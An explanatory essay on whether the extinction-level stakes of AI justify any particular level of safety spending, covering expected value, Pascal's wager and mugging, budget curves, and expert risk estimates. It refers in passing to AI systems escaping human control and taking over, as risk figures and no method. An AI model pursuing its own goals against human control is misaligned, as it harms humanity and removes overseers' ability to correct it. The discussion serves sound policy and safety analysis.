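# Whether unbounded catastrophe stakes can justify any particular level of AI safety spending

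## What does the argument from extinction-level stakes claim?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It includes research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests of new systems before release, and rules about who may build which systems. Part of the field deals with the worst case, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue their own goals, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Philosophers call this an existential risk, meaning the risk of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors unable to recover.

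Nobody knows how large the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is. Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 10% over a century, the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or something close to it. Some people who find numbers like these credible conclude that preparing for AI is worth any cost because it might end everything.

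### The premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Human extinction would forfeit a future of value V.
2. V is enormous, or has no upper limit.
3. Spending on AI safety lowers the probability of extinction by some amount greater than zero.
4. One should choose the option with the highest expected value.
5. Therefore, spending on AI safety is worth any cost.

"Value" here means a number that measures how good an outcome is, which decision theorists often call utility. For present purposes, the unit can be human lives.

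"Probability" here means a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident someone is that something will happen. It can't mean a frequency, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Shulman and Thornley face the same difficulty with any catastrophe that would kill at least five billion people. None has happened, so they rely on near misses, statistical models and trends in technology. Two well-informed people can therefore hold quite different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. This matters for premise 3, which concerns the difference between the baseline risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything more, and the probability after the spending. That difference is usually much smaller than the baseline risk, and there is less evidence about it.

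The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on decision theory, gives the example of a choice between charity A, which saves one person for certain, and charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of B is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, against one life for A, so anyone who accepts premise 4 gives to B, even though B will probably save no one.

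Spending on AI safety resembles Charity B. If it lowers the probability of extinction by Δ, its expected value is Δ × V. To pass the test in premise 4, this must exceed the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the money. For a donor, the alternative might be bed nets against malaria. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life. The alternative might also be work on another threat to human survival, such as engineered pandemics, in which case V appears on both sides of the comparison.

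Budgets grow by increments, so the useful quantity is the marginal change, which is the difference the next unit of spending makes. A safety programme may be excellent value as a whole even if its last million dollars achieves almost nothing. Premise 3 is only that spending lowers the risk by some amount, which could be true whether or not the tenth billion dollars lowers it as much as the first.

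The conclusion that any cost is justified, taken literally, follows only if V is infinite. If V is enormous but finite, Δ × V is also finite, and a large enough cost exceeds it. With an infinite V, Δ × V exceeds every finite cost for any Δ above zero. Defending this version requires accepting something close to fanaticism, the view that a chance of a large enough good, however slim, is better than any sure good.

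### How large is V supposed to be?

The best-known figures come from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a scenario he considered conservative, humanity never leaves Earth and its population stays at one billion for another billion years. That comes to 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then have the same expected value as saving a hundred million people (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8). Bostrom's figures for a future with space settlement and digital minds are far larger.

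If V is 10^16 lives, a $5,000 gift to AI safety need only lower the probability of extinction by 10^-16 to match the one life that the same gift would save through bed nets. No study could detect or rule out an effect that small, which is why people who accept this figure for V tend to grant premise 3 easily.

The figure depends on strong assumptions about future people, one of which is moral. Nearly all of the 10^16 lives are those of people who don't exist yet and never would after an extinction. Bostrom's sum counts each of those missing lives as a loss equal to the death of someone alive today. Many people reject this because they think it matters a great deal that existing people live well, and much less, or not at all, that more happy people come to exist.

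Other assumptions are factual. The 10^16 lives will exist only if humanity avoids extinction now and for the next ten million centuries. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction in each century must be no more than one or two in a million, but many of the writers most worried about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20%. Thorstad also thinks a steady population of one billion is far from a conservative assumption, because standard demographic models leave a significant chance that the population falls well below that.

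A small calculation in the spirit of Thorstad's models shows how much the value of reducing extinction risk this century depends on the risk in later centuries. Bostrom's population gives a billion lives per century. If every later century carries a 1% risk of extinction, a humanity that survives this century can expect about 99 more, or roughly 10^11 lives. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth about 1,000 lives instead of a hundred million. With a 20% risk per century, it is worth about 40. At $5,000 per life, the value of the reduction falls from $500 billion to $5 million with the 1% risk and $200,000 with the 20% risk.

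Defenders of the large figures reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. If that's true, the estimate returns to roughly the original number. The size of V therefore depends largely on a forecast about risk in centuries nobody has experienced. Thorstad's calculations show that the 2013 figure needs this forecast, though not that the forecast is wrong.

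The moral assumption matters at least as much, as Bostrom's own later work shows most clearly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). With it, medicine could hold death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching it now is better than never launching it as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

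Under the same inequality, the threshold would fall to about 33% if success brought 60 years of remaining life instead of 1,400. Bostrom also considers models in which safety work makes a later launch less dangerous, and in many of those a delay of some years is best. The paper doesn't retract his earlier argument, because it leaves the interests of possible future generations for another occasion. But whether those generations count greatly changes the acceptable risk. Removing a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of extinction is worth enormous sacrifices if 10^16 future people count, while a chance of well over one half can be worth running if they are left out.

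### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who invoke the stakes of extinction may be defending any of three claims. The weakest is that the stakes justify some spending on AI safety. A stronger claim is that they justify more than the world spends today. The strongest is that they justify a particular sum, or any cost.

The first claim is true if at least one affordable project does more good by lowering the risk than the same money would do elsewhere. A person can believe this even if they assume a modest V and don't care about the far future.

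The second claim needs evidence that, at today's level of spending, the next dollar would do more good in AI safety than in its best alternative use. Several economists think it would. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low probability of AI-caused extinction, and they conclude that current efforts are insufficient. That conclusion calls for some caution, because what a planner would pay to eliminate a risk only sets an upper limit on a sensible budget. How much to spend within that limit depends on how much risk reduction the money can buy. In the same model, a planner who can't eliminate the risk may prefer to do without the technology altogether, but whether to build AI is a separate decision from how much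 to spend on safety.

The third claim is much harder to establish, and some of the people who argue most forcefully for the second don't make it. In an interview published by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), the economist Charles Jones declined to name an exact figure for spending on AI risk but said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones's modelling points to at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and in some scenarios to more than 20%. Both ends of that range support spending more than today, but they differ by a factor of twenty, so the range is little help to someone setting next year's budget.

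The three claims are easy to confuse in slogans about extinction, because the same fact, that everyone might die, is used to support all of them. Critics can confuse them too. A critic who shows that "any cost" is absurd may conclude that current spending must be about right, which doesn't follow. Shulman and Thornley keep the two claims apart. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots" because people use it to show that governments should do more, but it also implies that governments should impose extreme costs on everyone now alive for minuscule reductions in risk. Their own case for doing more relies only on the interests of present people. Whether and how the best budget depends on V is a separate question from whether today's budget is too small.

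### Who is supposed to pay?

The phrase "worth any cost" also doesn't specify who would bear the cost. A private donor, an AI company and a government could accept the same premises and still face very different decisions.

The donor has the smallest budget but the most freedom, because nobody else has to agree that future people matter or that long odds are acceptable. A single gift, however, can reduce the risk only slightly. Thorstad discusses an estimate from the neighbouring field of biosecurity, in which a $250 billion programme lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its starting level. A $5,000 gift is one fifty-millionth of that sum. If the benefit spreads evenly over the money, the gift removes two ten-billionths of the original risk. The donor's case for giving therefore depends almost entirely on multiplying a tiny difference-making probability (the probability that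 this particular gift averts the catastrophe) by a huge V.

A company that builds advanced AI has far more money, and its own products are a source of the risk. It can reduce the danger by funding research, testing for longer, or holding a system back. But it also has rivals, and Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and nations racing to build powerful AI may cut corners, and that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. This makes premise 3 less secure for a company than it looks. If a cautious developer spent so much on safety that it fell out of the race, the total risk might barely change, or could even rise if a more careless rival took its place.

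A government can raise more money than a donor or a single company, and it can pass laws that change what every company in its territory does, so it could affect the risk much more. But it spends other people's money. Shulman and Thornley point out that most citizens care only to a limited degree about whether future generations come to exist, so a policy of extreme sacrifice for those generations would be democratically unacceptable. This objection doesn't dispute the argument's premises. A donor who is convinced by the argument may act on it, but an official would also have to justify the spending to people who aren't convinced.

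### Where critics attack the argument

People who give no weight to those who may never exist dispute premises 1 and 2, as do people who cap how good a future can be or count later lives for less. One objection to premise 3 is that the chance of making a difference is too small or too poorly known. That would make the argument similar to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward. Anyone who ignores tiny probabilities, or follows a rule for choosing without probabilities, must reject premise 4. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of such gambles has some unpalatable feature, which is one reason premise 4 still has defenders. Cost-benefit analysis replaces V with what living people would pay for their own safety. Budget rules for companies and regulators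 concern the final step, from a risk worth reducing to a sum worth spending.

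## Can the size of the stakes fix a budget by itself?

If every cost is worth paying only when V is infinite, the argument depends on how to treat infinite values in an expected value calculation. Philosophers have worked on that question for decades, mostly through Pascal's wager, a much older argument for believing in God.

### Infinite stakes and Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should still choose the religious life, or "wager for God". Let p be someone's probability that God exists. If God does exist, the person who wagers for God gains salvation, which Pascal took to be infinitely good. Every other outcome has a finite value. So for any p above zero, however small, wagering for God has an expected value of p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite, while wagering against God has a finite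 expected value. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson mention a 2020 essay in which Derek Leben uses the same reasoning to argue that the risks of developing AI outweigh the benefits because it might lead to an infinite loss.

If a payoff is infinite, any act with some chance of securing it has infinite expected value. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that Pascal's conclusion therefore doesn't follow even if all his premises are true. Someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value of this plan is ½ × ∞ plus something finite, which is infinite. The same is true of a plan to wager for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies. Hájek adds that a person who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some chance of becoming a believer, so having the beer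 also has infinite expected value, as does every other act on Pascal's assumptions.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety budget. Suppose survival is worth ∞ and the baseline risk is 10%. With no spending, the expected value is 0.9 × ∞, which is ∞. It is also ∞ if a dollar raises the chance of survival by 10^-20, or if a trillion dollars raises it to 99%, and subtracting the trillion changes nothing. Counting only the gain from spending, Δ × V, doesn't rank the two budgets either, because the gain is infinite for both.

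Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal by considering someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God. If it lands tails, they are back where they started and have the same reason to toss again. Someone who keeps tossing will almost certainly wager for God in the end. Robertson replied that this fails if the odds worsen quickly enough. If the person instead rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on, and wagers only when one particular side comes up, the chance of ever wagering for God is only ½. Whoever is right about Pascal, Monton's argument is little use for setting a budget, because a donor who reasoned this way would give a dollar and then have the same reason to give another, with no point at which to stop.

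Options can tie in expected value even if no possible future is infinitely good. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes the St. Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize is 2^n happy lives if that takes n flips. Each of the infinitely many possible results adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A second version of the game that gives one life fewer whatever happens is plainly worse, but its expected value is also infinite, so the two tie. Such ties also arise for anyone whose probabilities for ever larger futures shrink as slowly as the chances in this game. Economic models that allow unlimited losses have a related problem.

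Infinite stakes can also compete with each other. Pascal's critics soon pointed out that other gods might offer infinite rewards, or punish people who backed the wrong one, and Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. In the case of AI, an endless future might contain infinite suffering as well as infinite happiness. Giving some probability to each means subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, finds the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, since they may give some credence to a theory on which an option is infinitely good and some to a theory on which it is infinitely bad.

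In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom argues that the rival infinities would cancel out only if their probabilities balanced exactly, down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond. Such a balance is very unlikely, because the probabilities rest on hunches, loose analogies and the opinions of various authorities.

Being almost sure that V is finite doesn't help much either. Multiplying infinity by a one-in-a-billion credence that V is infinite still gives infinity, so a sceptic with even that much credence gets the same ties as a believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

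### What the repairs restore

A 90% chance of an infinite good seems obviously better than a 10% chance of the same good. Several philosophers have tried to build a decision theory that ranks them this way.

One approach replaces ∞ with an infinite number that obeys ordinary arithmetic. The surreal numbers, invented by the mathematician John Conway, include such a number, ω, which is larger than every ordinary number but still larger than ω/2. If salvation is worth ω, tossing a coin for it is worse than choosing it outright. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2021) develops this idea into a full decision theory. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) instead uses relative utilities, which compare options by ratios. Hájek also considers a two-part measure of value that first compares the chances of the infinite good, then uses finite goods to break ties.

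In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) discuss a similar case, in which an action raises the probability that an infinite population of happy people will exist from 0.50 to 0.51. The expected total value is infinite with or without the action. Their rule instead multiplies the change in each possible person's chance of existing by the value of that person's life, then adds up the results. Each of infinitely many people gains an extra 0.01 chance of a happy life, so the action is better, and no finite cost could reverse that ranking.

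These repairs make it possible to rank budgets again, so a trillion dollars is better than one dollar if it buys a higher chance of survival. But they don't set a limit on spending. As Baker observes, ω multiplied by any ordinary probability above zero still exceeds every finite number, so the next trillion is also worth spending if it lowers the risk at all. Bostrom examines a similarly structured rule that maximises the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad. Under this rule, a 0.00000000000001% improvement would justify a calamity that wiped out a million human species.

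One exception is an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Multiplying an infinite value by such a probability can give a finite one, and then costs matter again. This is partly why Chen and Rubio conclude that the right choice in Pascal's problem depends on one's probabilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson also describe cases that their rule does not settle, such as a future with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. They think real choices about the distant future may well be like that, and if so, it is possible that no option is better than any other.

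So an infinite V doesn't set a specific budget, because it implies either that all budgets rank equally, that they can't be compared, or that spending should continue for as long as it lowers the risk.

Hájek's simplest repair replaces the wager's infinite reward with a finite one. Among all the people who will ever consider the wager, someone assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would make the wager worthwhile even for that person. A defender of AI safety spending can likewise say that V is very large but finite.

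### Finding the best budget when V is finite

Let x be the amount spent on safety and R(x) the probability of catastrophe that remains after spending it. The total cost is the money plus the expected loss:

x + V × R(x)

The best budget makes this total as small as possible. Another dollar adds one dollar to the first term and takes V times the marginal risk reduction off the second. While that product is more than one dollar, it pays to go on. If later dollars achieve less than earlier ones, the place to stop is where

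V × (marginal risk reduction) = 1.

If even the first dollar falls short of this, the best budget is zero.

Suppose V covers only the people alive today. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values each life at roughly $10 million, about what US policymakers use. Applying that figure to all 8 billion people, which is generous because poorer countries use lower figures, gives V = $80 quadrillion, or 80 million in units of a billion dollars. Let the baseline risk be 10%. At the best budget, the last billion dollars should then lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 80 million. V determines this cut-off, but how much money it takes to reach it depends on R.

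The stakes cap the budget at 10% of $80 quadrillion, or $8 quadrillion. That is dozens of times the world's annual output, so the cap rules out very little. Growiec and Prettner's hypothetical planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to escape a 1% risk entirely, and Jones puts the value of avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. Both figures are upper limits too. Jones also suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, but he adds that this depends on how effective the spending is.

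### Two curves with the same stakes

Nobody has measured R, so consider two simple possibilities, with x in billions of dollars:

- Curve A: R(x) = 0.1 × e^(−0.1x)
- Curve B: R(x) = 0.1 / (1 + x)

Curves A and B both start at a 10% risk. On curve A, every $6.9 billion spent halves the remaining risk. On curve B, the first halving takes $1 billion, the second $2 billion, the third $4 billion, and so on.

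| Total spending | Risk left on curve A | Risk left on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| $10 billion | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| $36 billion | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| $136 billion | 0.00001% | 0.07% |

On curve A, the marginal risk reduction is 0.01 × e^(−0.1x). Setting V times this equal to 1 gives x = 10 × ln(0.01V), which is 10 × ln(800,000), or about $136 billion. On curve B, the marginal risk reduction is 0.1/(1 + x)², so x = √(0.1V) − 1, or about $2,800 billion. The stakes and the baseline risk are the same in both cases, but curve B's budget is about twenty times curve A's. Curve B gives the larger budget even though early spending works better on it, because its remaining risk disappears so slowly.

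Making V a million times larger raises the number of lives at stake from 8 billion to 8 × 10^15, close to the 10^16 in Bostrom's estimate for a future spent on Earth. On curve A, the best budget rises by 10 × ln(1,000,000), or about $138 billion, to $274 billion. On curve B, it rises a thousandfold, to $2.8 quadrillion, which is more than twenty times what the world produces in a year. Counting future generations therefore adds about $138 billion to the best budget if curve A is right, and more than the value of everything people own if curve B is right.

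On curve A, if each dollar were a tenth as effective, so that the exponent was −0.01x, the best budget would be about $1.1 trillion. A tenfold error about how well safety research works would therefore change the best budget much more than a millionfold error about V, the value of the future.

Another possibility is that money can remove only part of the risk. Suppose that half of the 10% comes from sources that no safety budget can reduce, such as a secret project in another country, and that the other half falls as on curve A. The best budget is then about $129 billion, slightly less than before. An expected loss of $4 quadrillion remains, but that is no reason to spend more if the money wouldn't reduce it.

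Existing models don't settle which shape is right. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the danger falls exponentially as safety knowledge accumulates, which looks like curve A. But that curve plots danger against knowledge, not dollars, and if each further piece of knowledge costs more than the last, the danger falls more slowly with spending. The rate at which research produces knowledge is also an assumption, chosen to reproduce a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which stricter safety requirements cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Even good data on the first few billion dollars would be weak evidence about the next few hundred billion, and that stretch of the curve determines the best budget.

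### Ranking projects that lower the same risk

Some decisions don't depend on V. Suppose a funder has $10 million and two proposals. The first would lower the probability of extinction by three in a million and the second by two in a million, so their expected values are 0.000003 × V and 0.000002 × V. The first is one and a half times as good whether V is 8 billion lives or 10^16, because V cancels out of the ratio. People who disagree about the value of the future can therefore still agree on how to rank the proposals, and a funder who has already set the total budget can divide it without estimating V.

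An infinite V gives the same ranking if infinite prospects are compared by probability. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed this rule to break ties in Pascal's wager. Under his rule, when the expected values are all infinite, a person should choose the act most likely to win the prize.

V matters again when the options do different kinds of good. It matters when comparing safety research with bed nets, because the bed nets save a definite number of people whatever the future is worth. It also matters if one project would prevent extinction and another would prevent a disaster from which humanity would recover. Safety work often has everyday benefits too, such as making AI systems harder for criminals to misuse. Those benefits could decide which of two projects is better if V is modest, but they hardly count if V is enormous.

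### When more spending raises the risk

This argument assumes that R falls as spending rises. If a project raises the probability of catastrophe, a larger V makes the project worse, and the same reasoning would justify paying any cost to stop it.

Safety spending can do harm in several ways. Some safety research makes AI systems more capable. Methods for getting a model to follow instructions, for example, also make it a better product, and may bring more dangerous systems closer. Paying for delay may also do harm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Moving computing power from capability research to safety lowers risk by giving safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But it also raises risk by keeping the company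 at each level for longer, because in the model a capable system is dangerous in every month of use. Gan also cites a result by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that faster technological progress can lower the total risk over time if standing still is unsafe.

None of this means that safety spending usually backfires. In Gan's baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, although Gan describes these figures as products of risk judgements rather than estimates. But the possibility of harm is a further problem for premise 3. A grant with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by two in a million would probably help, but on average it would raise the risk by 0.2 in a million. With V at $80 quadrillion, that is an expected loss of $16 billion. A very large V makes tiny effects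 on risk decisive, and it can be hard to know even whether effects that small are good or bad.

Taking money for AI safety from work on pandemics or nuclear war also raises the chance of losing the future to those threats. On curve A, once AI safety has received $136 billion, the next billion lowers the risk by only about one in 80 million. If that billion would have lowered the risk by more in a pandemic programme, moving it to AI safety lowers humanity's overall chance of survival. This holds for any V, including an infinite one if people rank prospects by probability.

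Ordinary spending can count as protection too. Bostrom suggests that ending hunger, or building a fairer and better educated society, may make humanity more likely to survive and to use its powers well. If so, even someone who cared only about an infinite future would have reason to spend some money on schools.

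## Is spending on AI safety a case of Pascal's mugging?

A finite V avoids the ties and undefined sums that come with infinite stakes, but it can still be large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. Pascal's mugging is the standard example of how that goes wrong. Skeptics of the case for AI safety often say that its donors are making the same mistake as someone who pays the mugger.

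### The mugger's offer

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with ten times the money. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal finds this promise much harder to believe, since he doubts that the mugger has that much.

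The mugger claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 10^18 extra happy days in return. The expected value of accepting is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up. Pascal puts no limit on the value of happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

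Pascal arguably went wrong by naming a probability before he heard how much the mugger was promising. When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered his probability as the offer grew, and he could have done the same when the offer involved magic. Yudkowsky (2007), who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, gives a reason to think this defence fails.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3^3^3...) with about 7.6 trillion threes, and the fourth arrow repeats that step to make an even larger number.

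Solomonoff induction, a precise version of Occam's razor, bases the starting probability of a claim like this on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves that probability, so 20 bits bring it down to about one in a million, and 332 bits to about 10^-100. Yudkowsky (2013) grants in *Pascal's Muggle* that a story about a wizard from another universe might well need more than 332 bits, which would justify enough doubt to refuse an offer to save 10^100 people. But refusing an offer to save 10^(10^100) people on the same grounds would require a description about 10^100 bits long, and the offer fits on one line. A mugger can always make the number of people promised grow faster than the length of its description.

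If we give scenarios like this some probability, then every action, not just paying a mugger, has a minute chance of affecting unimaginable numbers of people, and the sum that defines its expected value doesn't converge. Yudkowsky thinks the stakes in Bostrom's version are too small to show this, because it's easy to put the chance that a stranger has such powers below one in 10^18.

### Hanson's leverage penalty

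The economist Robin Hanson proposed a further reason for doubt, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. In a world of N people, only a few can each have sole control over what happens to everyone else. Someone who knows nothing about their own place in that world should therefore start with a probability of roughly 1/N of being one of those few.

Suppose the mugger offers to save 10^100 lives. The starting probability is then about 10^-100, so the expected value is one life. If he raises the offer to 10^200 lives, the probability falls to 10^-200 and the expected value is still one life. But saving a life for five dollars would be a bargain, so Yudkowsky also keeps the complexity penalty. If the story takes 20 bits to describe, the expected value falls to about a millionth of a life, and Pascal should not pay.

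Strong enough evidence can change this. Suppose the sky splits open on the mugger's command, and that this is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he isn't. The expected value of paying him rises a billionfold, to about a thousand lives, and paying becomes sensible. He could not have achieved this by naming a bigger number.

This rule still gives odd results. Someone who follows it hands over five dollars after the sky has split open, while putting the probability that the mugger is honest at about 10^-97. Yudkowsky also imagines a physicist whose simple equations fit everything that telescopes have recorded, but imply that humanity's descendants could number 10^(10^100). Anyone who applied the penalty strictly would have to reject the equations, whatever the data, because they would give people alive today too much influence. Several readers of the essay objected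 that a probability should reflect what the world is like, not whether it leads to awkward decisions. Another asked whether bystanders, who hear the same offer and see the same sky but have no leverage themselves, may believe the mugger when his target may not. Yudkowsky knew of no better proposal but described the problem as wide open.

The penalty does little to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10^80 century-long lives, and that the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived on Earth are in a position to affect them all. The starting probability of being one of those people is around 10^-68. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky argues that ordinary experience supplies far more, because hardly any of those future lives would look like a life on Earth today. The argument assumes that people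 can take their experience at face value and aren't, for example, living in one of many simulations of the past. It also shows only that people alive now may be able to affect the far future, which leaves open whether a particular grant would.

### Karnofsky's adjustment for weak evidence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, raised a different objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. They expect most restaurants to be ordinary, and three reviews are too few to change their minds. Karnofsky argues that donors should likewise combine each estimate of a charity's impact with a prior, meaning what they would have believed without that estimate.

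In his model, the prior for an action's value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Combining the two gives an adjusted value of

X / (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is adjusted down to 5. The mugger's claim is so rough that its error, s, is as large as the claim itself, X, so the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²). This value falls as the claim grows, from 0.5 for a claim of 1 to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

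This depends on the shape of the prior and on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. A bell curve gives almost no probability to actions thousands of times better than normal, whereas a prior that allowed for an occasional huge success would shrink large claims much less. If s stayed at 3 however large the claim, the adjusted value would be X/10, so larger claims would again have larger adjusted values. Karnofsky accepts that priors are hard to justify. It isn't clear, for example, whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has the averages for these groups.

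Karnofsky had heard people argue that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. The adjustment is a good answer to this argument. He has also said that it rules out only those existential risk charities that have no strong argument that their work will make a difference.

### A high risk is not enough

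A common answer to the charge of mugging is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, the argument goes, nobody needs astronomical stakes to take it seriously. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this answer and the original charge are both wrong. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

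Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passerby's wallet. The chance that he can do it is one in a bajillion, but ten bajillion people will share the result. When the passerby objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

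An enormous baseline risk of catastrophe is not a convincing reason to hand a mugger your wallet if doing so almost certainly won't change that risk. Whether an offer is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that accepting it would make a difference. A defender of AI safety spending therefore has to argue that the spending has a high enough probability of making a difference, and a high probability of catastrophe doesn't establish that.

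Thornley thinks many people's chance of making a difference is high enough to avoid Pascal's mugging, because the outcome is still undecided and his readers are at most about four introductions away from the presidents and chief executives who will shape it. This part of the argument is much weaker than the rest. A person four introductions away from a president may still have very little chance of changing the president's mind, and Thornley gives no figure for the odds beyond saying that they are far better than one in a bajillion.

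One reader replied that Thornley was attacking a straw man, because everyone they knew who declined to give to AI safety already thought their chance of helping was too low. Another pointed out that people often cite a high p(doom) when discussing what a government should do, not what one person should do. The argument then needs the premise that society could substantially lower a high risk if it tried, which is much easier to believe. Thornley agreed that this premise could be left unstated. He also agreed with a reader who noted that anyone with a small chance of averting a catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one. People in the field think some respected projects are making things worse, and they disagree about which.

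The most important addition to Thornley's argument is that small reductions in risk can add up. Suppose each of 10,000 people can lower the risk by one in a million. Each might dismiss their own contribution as negligible, but together they would lower the risk by one percentage point. If they all refuse for fear of a mugging, they lose a reduction that every one of them would have wanted to buy. Payments to the mugger don't add up in the same way, because if he has no powers, they all fail.

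Tiny odds can also come from very different places. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares a man who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, most people would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits everything they believe about weather, while the magic would force them to throw out their picture of the world. Kaczmarek concludes that people may disregard outcomes that occur only in pictures of the world they scarcely believe. (Whether people may ignore outcomes merely because they are improbable is a separate question.)

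By this test, AI safety is a long shot at worst for anyone who takes seriously the possibility of AI systems escaping human control. Someone who finds that idea fantastic can still call it a mugging. An offer can also be a mugging without involving magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), the mugger is a stranger in a pub whose claims about the future are plausible. He explains to a descendant of Pascal that there is a minute chance that an everyday act, such as buying the stranger a pint, will affect humanity's long-term future.

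### How high is the baseline risk?

The baseline probability of catastrophe still matters because it limits how much any programme can reduce the risk. If that probability were 10^-12, no programme could lower it by more than 10^-12. Most published expert estimates are far higher, and some have risen sharply.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. That November, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk for the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead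 without precautions that slow them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three at the current pace. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

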